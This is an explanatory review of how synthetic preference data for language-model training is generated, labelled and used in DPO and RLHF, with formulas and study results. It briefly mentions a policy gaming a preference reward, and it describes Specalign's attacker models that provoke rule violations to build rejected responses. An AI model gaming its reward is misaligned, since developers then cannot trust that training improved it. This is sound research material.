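# Synthetic and augmented preference data for language models: making comparisons, checking them, and how much their quality matters

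## What a preference dataset contains and how training uses it

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between pieces of text. Developers use it to fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text. This gives it wide knowledge but no particular tendency to answer well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about it, but developers wouldn't want the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

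Developers deal with this in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Training on comparisons usually comes later. Comparisons are often easier to collect from people than example responses, since picking the better of two responses takes less skill than writing a good one.

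In the early 2020s, people gave nearly all the verdicts. Now other language models write most of the responses and give many of the verdicts. Such data is called *synthetic*, and it is *augmented* when a developer starts from an existing dataset and replaces or alters part of it. How much its quality matters depends on how training uses each comparison.

### One pair, and a ranked list of four

The basic unit is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. The response marked better is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. A minimal example comes from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of an open-source training library:

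| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| prompt | The sky is |
| chosen | blue. |
| rejected | green. |

Real pairs have the same three fields, and their responses can run to thousands of words. Some datasets instead store two whole conversations. For these, the library uses the longest opening the two conversations share as the prompt, according to Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*.

The record has no field for how much better "blue" is than "green", who decided, how sure they were, or where either response came from. A pair with an excellent answer and a page of gibberish is recorded the same way as a pair with two nearly equal answers. Some datasets keep scores in extra columns, but the standard training losses don't use them.

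Labellers often rank several responses at once. Suppose four responses explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue: A is correct and simple, B is correct but too technical, C is vague, and D is wrong. The ranking A, B, C, D yields six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In general, $K$ responses yield $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which gives 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt.

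Those pairs overlap heavily (A appears in three of the six above). When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent, the model overfit in a single pass, meaning it fit the training examples at the expense of new ones. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one training step fixed the problem. So six pairs from one ranking probably carry less information than six pairs from six prompts, and a dataset's pair count can overstate how much information it contains.

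### From comparisons to scores

To learn from verdicts, training needs some account of how verdicts arise. Nearly all methods borrow one from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each response has a hidden score $s$, and the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

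Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

The model allows for disagreement when two responses are similar in quality, and people do disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But the model assumes one scale of quality for everybody. A single scale cannot represent two groups of readers with opposite tastes, and fitting the model to their pooled judgments produces a compromise that may suit neither group.

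### The first route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward in place of the hidden score.

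Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to the ones it learned from, so without the penalty the policy can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The penalty also helps keep the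 responses varied.

This route works, but the developer has to train a second model and generate text throughout the run. PPO also needs a third network, a critic, which adds computation and memory (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

### The second route: DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. (*Preference optimisation* without the "direct" covers both routes.) Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

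$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words: take the probability that the reference model gives each response, and multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by beta. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

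$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in probabilities that the policy and the reference model can supply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]$$

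again averaged over all pairs. Each logarithm in the bracket is a log-ratio: how much more likely the response has become since training began. The quantity $m$ is the margin, which is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, scaled by beta.

The gradient gives the direction and size of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\;\sigma(-m)\;\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

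- The bracket is the direction. A training step goes against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down.
- The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair. It is near 1 when the policy's current margin contradicts the label and falls towards 0 once the margin is large, so pairs that the policy already gets right soon stop mattering. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the model could degenerate.
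- Beta scales the whole update and also sits inside the margin.

Partway through training, with beta at 0.1, the chosen response in a pair might have a log-ratio of +2, which means it is now about seven times as likely as it was under the reference model. The rejected response might have a log-ratio of −1, which means it is about a third as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The table compares this pair with a pair at the start of training and with the same two responses with the label swapped.

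| Case | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Worked example | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Same responses, label swapped | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The last row matters most for data quality. The loss has no term for the chance that a label is wrong, so training treats every label as correct. If the swapped label is a flipped label, meaning one that wrongly marks the worse response as chosen, the mislabeled pair gets a larger weight than the correctly labeled pair did, because the policy already had the order right.

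A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model because the policy doesn't have to move as far to fit a label. For the policy to imply a 95% probability that the chosen response wins, the margin has to reach about 3. That takes a difference of about 30 between the two log-ratios at a beta of 0.1, and about 6 at a beta of 0.5.

Values of beta are not comparable across all recipes. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses can produce large log-ratios, and many developers now divide each log-ratio by the response's length. In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on a family of Swiss open models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used this version with a beta of 25. For a response of 250 tokens, this is equivalent to a beta of 0.1 without the division, since 25/250 = 0.1.

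The margin also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin, 0.3, as +2 and −1. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen response becomes *less* likely, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

Where would all this end if training ran until the loss could go no lower? Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the answer for the case where chosen and rejected responses are independent draws:

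$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the frequencies of a response among the chosen and among the rejected. With beta at 0.1 the exponent is 10. A response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of about a thousand over one that is equally common in both. Actual runs often stop after one pass through the data, so they fall well short of this limit. Still, the formula makes it clear what DPO amplifies: whatever separates the two piles, whether or not it makes an answer better.

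### On-policy and off-policy responses

The two routes differ in where the policy's training responses come from. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, and responses from any other source are off-policy. Reinforcement learning generates its responses during training, so it is more or less on-policy. DPO can use either kind. Rafailov and colleagues described sampling both responses from the reference model, which is the policy's starting point, but expected practitioners to prefer reusing public datasets, which contain other models' text.

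Even a dataset that starts on-policy becomes off-policy as the policy changes. Online DPO avoids this by making new pairs during the run. Xu and colleagues did this for their 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt in a batch, they sampled 12 responses from the current policy, had an AI judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses) score them, and paired the best with the worst. They then updated the policy before starting the next batch. Fixed responses from stronger models are cheaper, but Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that they train the policy on text it is unlikely to produce itself.

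### From human verdicts to model verdicts

People labelled the first well-known datasets. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, screened them with a test, and collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The method became famous because labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version, whose data became known as HH-RLHF. Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week on new human comparisons.

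At the end of 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model to judge harmlessness according to written principles. In 2023, UltraFeedback used a model to score responses from a pool of models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, later took the same approach with its open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

The reasons were mostly practical. Song cites cost and the variability of human judgements. Speed and scale also mattered. In the online run for Apertus 1.5 8B, the judge had to score some 2.9 million responses, 12 for each of about 243,000 prompts, and the whole run took less than 12 hours. No team of 40 people could do that, but the speed doesn't show whether a judge's verdicts are as good as theirs.

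### Where preference optimisation sits in 2026

Preference optimisation used to be the last big step in post-training. Post-training now also uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the reference or code passes its tests. RLVR needs no preference data, but it works only where a program can check the response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) gives three reasons why DPO remains in use: it takes less compute than on-policy learning, it works where a program can't check the response, and it provides a better starting point for RLVR than SFT alone.

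The best evidence for the last of these comes from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without each stage and averaged its scores over ten benchmarks:

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

These are single runs, so a one-point difference may be noise. But the model trained with all three stages scored 2.2 points higher than the one trained without DPO.

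Xu and colleagues instead put DPO after RLVR, and the average on their own development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B. Their models and tests differ from Olmo 3's, so the two sets of figures cannot show which order is better.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) does not use DPO. Its eight-stage pipeline ends with reinforcement learning against a preference reward. The team put this stage last because that reward is the easiest to game, and they wanted the policy to spend less time training against it.

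Some recipes have no preference stage. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes heavy SFT followed by 200 steps of RLVR. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies the same choice on the grounds that every prompt in its reinforcement learning data has a programmatic check, so a reward model would only add noise. That seems right for such data, but programmatic checks are little help for tasks where quality is a matter of judgement, such as writing a condolence letter.

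### Three things that can be synthetic

"Synthetic preference data" can refer to the prompt, the responses or the label, and a developer can replace any one of them while keeping the others. Xu and colleagues, for instance, kept the prompts from a dataset made for Olmo 3 but produced their own responses and labels.

| Data | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | OpenAI customers and labellers | the developer's own models | contractors |
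| HH-RLHF (2022) | crowdworkers | the developer's own models | crowdworkers |
| Olmo 3, size-labelled pairs (2025) | partly people, partly models | two Qwen3 models | the size of the model that wrote the response |
| Apertus 1.5, fixed pairs for the 70B (2026) | reused from Olmo 3's data | a pool of 24 models | an AI judge |

The responses have always been synthetic, but they now often come from models other than the one being trained, and people have mostly disappeared from the last column.

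According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data contains 125,000 pairs that an AI judge labelled and another 125,000 that were labelled without comparing the responses. In the second group, the response from a 32-billion-parameter model is always the chosen one, and the response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model is always the rejected one.

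## Choosing prompts and generating candidate responses

The easiest prompts to get for preference data are those the developer has already used for SFT. The policy has already learned to imitate good answers to them, so new prompts might teach it more, but reusing prompts seems to do little harm to performance. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared 100,000 prompts from its SFT data with unused prompts from the same public datasets, and DPO did slightly better with the unused ones. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, DPO did better with the reused ones. The best mix included both reused and unused prompts.

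Repeating a prompt with different pairs of responses doesn't help much either. When Lambert and colleagues expanded a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing the same four responses to each prompt in more ways, average performance stayed about the same and three benchmark scores fell slightly.

Developers can also have a model write prompts for skills that existing data covers poorly. Lambert and colleagues did this for instruction following, maths and code, using short descriptions of invented people to vary the requests. Only the instruction-following set helped, while the maths and code sets did not improve maths or code and slightly lowered the average score. In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from web documents on the humanities and social sciences. A model read each document, wrote an instruction that the document could have answered, and then answered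 the instruction itself. The team kept only instructions whose answers matched the document's main content. Each instruction specifies a genre, a length and a structure, so the instructions probably resemble essay assignments more than what people type into a chatbot.

### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Most research on preference data takes the prompts as given. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) used an AI judge's grades to sort 1,500 prompts into high, middle and low quality. Llama-3-8B wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. Both the best and the worst responses scored higher for high-quality prompts than for low-quality ones.

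A vague prompt weakens the chosen response and makes the rejected response more likely to be a trivial failure. The two are then easy to tell apart, so the pair soon contributes little to the DPO gradient.

This comparison can't show that wording is the cause, because clear prompts might also ask for easier things. The second experiment is better evidence, since it rewrites the prompts:

1. The target model writes two responses, and a reward model scores them.
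2. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o grades the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, and explains each grade.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt to fix the faults.
4. The target model answers the new prompt. The cycle repeats up to three times.

A prompt skipped the rewrite only if both of its initial responses scored above the threshold. Only about 30% of the initial responses did, so at least 70% of the prompts must have gone through a rewrite. The team ran this process on 32,000 prompts and trained two models on the original and the refined data, using DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. An AI judge gave the MT-Bench scores, out of 10. The AlpacaEval figure is the percentage of responses that an AI judge prefers to a baseline model's, adjusted for length.

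| Model and method | MT-Bench, original → refined | AlpacaEval, original → refined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 4.91 → 5.38 | 11.90 → 18.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 5.26 → 5.56 | 15.90 → 20.30 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.03 → 4.96 | 12.95 → 14.60 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 4.18 → 4.43 | 16.83 → 17.40 |

The gains are large for Llama and small for Mistral. For Llama with DPO, merely paraphrasing the prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score to 9.75, and filtering out weak examples lowered it to 9.00. Repairing specific faults, by contrast, helped. When the model made new pairs over three rounds of training, results were mixed, with the MT-Bench score falling in two of three set-ups.

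Grading and rewriting each prompt cost about $0.0026, or about $83 for one pass over all 32,000. Human checkers found that 88.4% of the refined prompts kept the core intent of the task. The changes in the rest probably do little harm, because the model writes fresh responses to the new prompt. The policy's reduced practice with vague prompts is a bigger concern, because users will keep sending them.

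### A varied pool of models

The most widely copied method for generating responses comes from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool and collected one response from each. They also added a short principle, such as one about honesty, to each model's instructions to vary its behaviour further. GPT-4 then rated the four responses together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. They ranked the responses by their average rating and formed preference pairs from the ranking.

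Lambert and colleagues kept these steps and updated the parts:

| | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63,967, from six public datasets | SFT prompts, unused prompts from the same sources, UltraFeedback's prompts, and prompts with added constraints |
| Model pool | 17 models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bard, ten Llama-based models and four other open models | GPT-4o and 21 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, plus the SFT version of the policy for some prompts |
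| Responses per prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Pairs | 340,025 | 271,409 for the 8B model, 334,302 for the 70B |

Tülu 3 uses the response with the highest average as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. If the four averages are 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses could be 0.25, 1.5 or 2.5.

If one model wrote all the best responses, the policy could learn to copy that model's style regardless of the content. Cui and colleagues therefore included several sizes of the same model family, so that similar styles appear in both good and bad responses.

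Two models' responses differ in content, tone, length and layout at once, so the label doesn't show which difference mattered. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair had 18% of their tokens in common, against 39% for two samples from a single model. A pool of other models also tends to miss the choices that the policy faces, since those models make different mistakes.

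The responses in such a dataset also become outdated. In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reported that about 80% of UltraFeedback's winning responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lambert and colleagues found that their own Tülu 3 mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B, and they suspect the gap is larger for the 70B because weaker models wrote most of UltraFeedback's responses. When they kept the prompts of three older datasets, including UltraFeedback, but regenerated the responses and labels, the new versions did better. Good prompts seem to stay useful longer than responses do, and anyone reusing Tülu 3's responses in 2026 also faces the problem of outdated responses.

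### Several samples from one model

Another option is to sample one model repeatedly on the same prompt, with enough randomness that the responses differ, and let a judge pick among them. The harmlessness pairs in *Constitutional AI* came from two such samples per prompt.

Two responses sampled from the same model share its tendencies, so they differ only by chance, and sometimes hardly at all. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to insult someone publicly. One sample from LLaMA-7B suggested a tweet, and the other suggested wording the insult more generally. Both helped the user do something unkind, and the judge put the probability that the second was better at 58%, which makes the label close to random.

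Repeated sampling also misses responses that the model is unlikely to write. If the model always makes the same mistake, every sample will contain it, so no label can correct it. Song describes a partial remedy called Verbalized Sampling, in which the model lists several plausible responses and their probabilities. This makes the candidates more varied, but still limits them to what the model can generate.

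### Asking for a better and a worse response

Yang and colleagues reduce near-ties by changing the prompt. Their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), makes two copies of each prompt. It adds a few words to one copy to request, say, a harmless response, and a few words to the other to request a harmful one. It keeps the wording of the two copies as similar as possible otherwise, to avoid unrelated differences between the responses. RLCD automatically labels the response to the first copy as the chosen one, without a judge. For the user with the insult, the first response was that the plan was a bad idea that could seriously affect the other person's life, and the second was that the user should go ahead.

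The team used a reward model and PPO to train one LLaMA-7B on such pairs and another on judged samples. When LLaMA-7B had also generated the data, GPT-4 preferred the RLCD model's responses in about 85% of comparisons, for both harmlessness and helpfulness. When the larger LLaMA-30B had generated the data, GPT-4 preferred them in 60% of comparisons for harmlessness and 48% for helpfulness.

A further test, in which a model relabeled the same contrasting responses, helps explain the drop. At 7B, policies trained on the automatic labels beat those trained on the model's labels in 86% of comparisons on harmlessness. At 30B, they won 55% on harmlessness and only 36% on story outlines. A weak model is apparently better at writing two contrasting responses than at telling them apart, and this advantage fades as judges improve. Current judges are much stronger than LLaMA-30B, so the main reasons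 to use RLCD now are cost and subjects that AI judges handle badly.

The two responses in an RLCD pair differ widely in the one quality that the prompt names, so the pairs tend not to include close calls. The rejected responses are also deliberately bad, in ways that a reasonably trained policy's responses may rarely be. RLCD doesn't check whether the model followed the words added to the prompt, and the label may be wrong when the model ignored them.

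### Revising a response

A developer can also start from one response and improve it. In *Constitutional AI*, the model revises its own responses. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When prompted to identify what is harmful in its response, the model writes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the response, it advises against the hacking for those reasons. The cycle can repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short list. Repeated revisions made the responses progressively less harmful, and critiquing before revising worked better than revising directly.

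Anthropic used these revisions for SFT and got its preference pairs from judged samples, but an original and its revision also make a natural pair, with the revision as the chosen response. The two differ in whatever the principle covers, so such pairs miss faults that no principle mentions, as well as faults that the model can't detect in its own writing. The revision can also change far more than the fault. In the wifi example, the whole response changed from helping to declining, and a policy trained on such pairs could simply learn to decline more often.

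D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried to keep the change small. In their method, contrastive revisions, the policy writes the rejected response, and a stronger model edits it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging, while leaving most of it alone. One prompt contained a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote that two of the five were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo's revision corrected the number and kept the outline. (It also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", so the edit wasn't quite minimal.)

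DPO amplifies irrelevant differences between responses along with relevant ones, so a model should learn more about quality from pairs with fewer irrelevant differences. To test this, the team made four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. The table gives the best change, in points, on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers. Unlike DPO, the team's own loss, APO-zero, rewards raising the chosen response's absolute probability as well as its probability relative to the rejected response.

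| Chosen and rejected responses | Tokens in common | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over the policy's response | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two samples from the policy, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own response over the policy's | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Two UltraFeedback responses, judged | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |

The first and third rows are the most informative to compare. In both, GPT-4-turbo produced the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one. The revisions did better by 5.55 points with DPO and 9.35 with APO-zero, which is good evidence that a controlled difference between the two responses matters and that a better chosen response isn't enough by itself.

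The evidence that revisions beat judged samples is weaker. Revisions did worse than judged samples with DPO, and on a later version of the benchmark the two scored nearly the same under either loss. All of these figures also come from the best of 18 checkpoints, which inflates the results for every method.

A revision keeps the original's plan, so this method tends to miss better responses that take a different approach. The policy also learns the editor's habits. After DPO on the revisions, its responses were 966 characters longer on average.

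### Planting errors

The reverse approach starts with a good response and makes a worse one. Lambert and colleagues did this by altering the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a packing list of three items that doesn't mention shoes. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt without the condition about shoes, and a model answers the easier version. If the answer includes boots, it breaks the original prompt's rule and can serve as the rejected response. Nearly 20,000 such pairs raised scores on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, and lowered average performance only slightly.

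Peng and colleagues introduced subtler flaws. They first tried treating human documents as chosen and model-written ones as rejected, but the policy could learn to distinguish human from model writing without learning what made a text good. They then took whichever of the two an AI judge scored higher and had a model make it worse in four respects, including emotion and depth of theme, while keeping it just as readable. They kept only the worsened versions that still scored close to the original. The gain was small for such an elaborate procedure. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.71 points more on human-preference benchmarks when trained on these pairs than when trained on the best competing dataset.

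A developer who plants errors knows how the two responses differ and can make the difference as small as the task needs. But the data then contains only the errors that somebody thought of, and a model can make other kinds of mistakes, such as a plausible but wrong step in a long argument.

### Pairs from a written specification

Some companies now publish long documents on how their models should behave. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned such a document into preference pairs. They sampled 8 to 13 rules at a time from OpenAI's model specification to form a small specification, with an order of priority for conflicts.

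Several models then take the roles of planner, attacker, defender and judge. The planner starts from an ordinary request and devises a way to provoke a violation. In one case, a teacher wants a story about a magical forest for a second-grade class, and the relevant rule is that the text must be suitable for sharing with children. The attacker writes the query, the defender answers it, and the judge checks the answer against the rules. If the defender breaks a rule within five attempts, its answer becomes the rejected response. The model to be trained then answers the same query with the specification in its prompt, and that answer becomes the chosen response.

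The team made ten such specifications, with 277 to 720 pairs each. Average compliance, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. These are useful gains from so little data, and a developer can regenerate the pairs whenever the rules change.

The two responses differ in whether they follow the rules, and the query is written to make following them hard. If the attacker never gets the defender to break a rule, the dataset has no pairs for that rule. Everyday requests are probably underrepresented. The core procedure also doesn't check whether the chosen response complies.

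### Pairs with a privacy guarantee

Human comparisons can contain sensitive material, such as a prompt that describes an illness. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, present a method called DPPrefSyn, which replaces a private dataset with a synthetic one under a formal guarantee. A randomised procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one comparison, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

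$$P[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$, changing one comparison can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. An observer therefore learns little about whether a given comparison was in the data. The guarantee covers each comparison separately, so it is weaker for someone who contributed fifty comparisons.

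The method works as follows:

1. It turns each private comparison into a list of numbers that represents how the chosen response differs in meaning from the rejected one.
2. It compresses these lists and groups similar ones, adding noise for privacy. Each group stands for a kind of taste.
3. It trains a simple reward model for each group, again with noise.
4. A language model writes several responses to a public prompt. The method picks a group at random, with larger groups more likely, and uses that group's reward model to select the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. It drops the pair if the scores are too close.

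Private text never enters the new dataset. With $\varepsilon = 2$, Pythia-2.8B trained with DPO on the synthetic pairs reached a 56.48% win rate on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, compared with 37.02% when trained on the real pairs. GPT-4o was the judge. Noise can't add information about what people prefer, so the advantage probably comes from the newly written responses.

The responses in each pair differ in broad matters of taste. A simple reward model that works on compressed summaries of meaning is likely to miss small factual errors. The method also discards groups with too few comparisons, so it can lose unusual preferences. Because the prompts are public, the data may lack the sensitive subjects that made the original comparisons private.

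## Labelling which response is better

Once a prompt has two or more responses, the developer needs a judgment of which is better. The judgment can come from a person, an AI judge, a reward model or a program that checks the answer. Olmo 3's size-labelled pairs don't need one. Human judgments are the usual standard for testing the other sources, but people often disagree with each other, which limits what these tests can show.

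### How often people agree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that recorded each annotator's judgment separately. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair, and they disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The figure for HelpSteer2 was 24%. Most of these disagreements came from differences in taste. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and its two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements that the team classified, and errors played a part in 14%.

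People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that labels on close pairs are partly noise. Annotators also disagree about whether to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other picked a winner.

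Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, show what careful human labelling involves. Three to five people judged each of about 40,000 pairs on a six-point scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Annotators of science prompts needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering. The team kept the three verdicts that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The remaining verdicts had a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

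$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With every verdict included, Zhang and colleagues got only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so a good part of the 0.89 probably comes from the filtering.

Human disagreement also makes agreement figures for AI judges hard to interpret. Suppose each person independently picks the better response 85% of the time. Two people then agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or about 75%, of pairs. A perfect judge would agree with one person 85% of the time and with the majority of three people 94% of the time. So an AI judge can agree with the majority more often than two people agree with each other and still be less accurate than a typical person.

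Four studies measured both kinds of agreement: *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) for persuasive arguments, *TaP* (2025) for general requests, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) for conversations about dementia care, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) for judgments of whether a response breaks a written rule.

| Task | People with each other | AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | 56% | 72% (majority vote) |
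| General requests | almost 80% | up to 90% |
| Dementia care | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.64 (majority vote) |
| Rule violations | 89% | 87% |

The two higher figures, measured against a majority vote, are expected from the arithmetic above. The last row is a fairer comparison because it measures the judge against individual annotators, and there the judge does about as well as a person.

### How an AI judge labels a pair

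Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a procedure that is still a good template:

1. The judge receives instructions on what makes a response good, the user's prompt, and the two responses.
2. It writes a short comparison of the two.
3. It then has to answer "1" or "2". The developer records the probability of each answer instead of only the likelier one.
4. The developer repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the results.

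If a judge gives a summary a 0.9 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, a much weaker preference than the first pass suggested.

On summaries, having the model write a comparison before choosing the better one raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding worked examples to the instructions didn't help, and eight examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

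Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person. AI labels have since become far cheaper. At the April 2026 prices listed in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), reading the same text in both orders would cost about $0.008 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.0002 with GPT-oss 120B, plus the cost of the judge's output.

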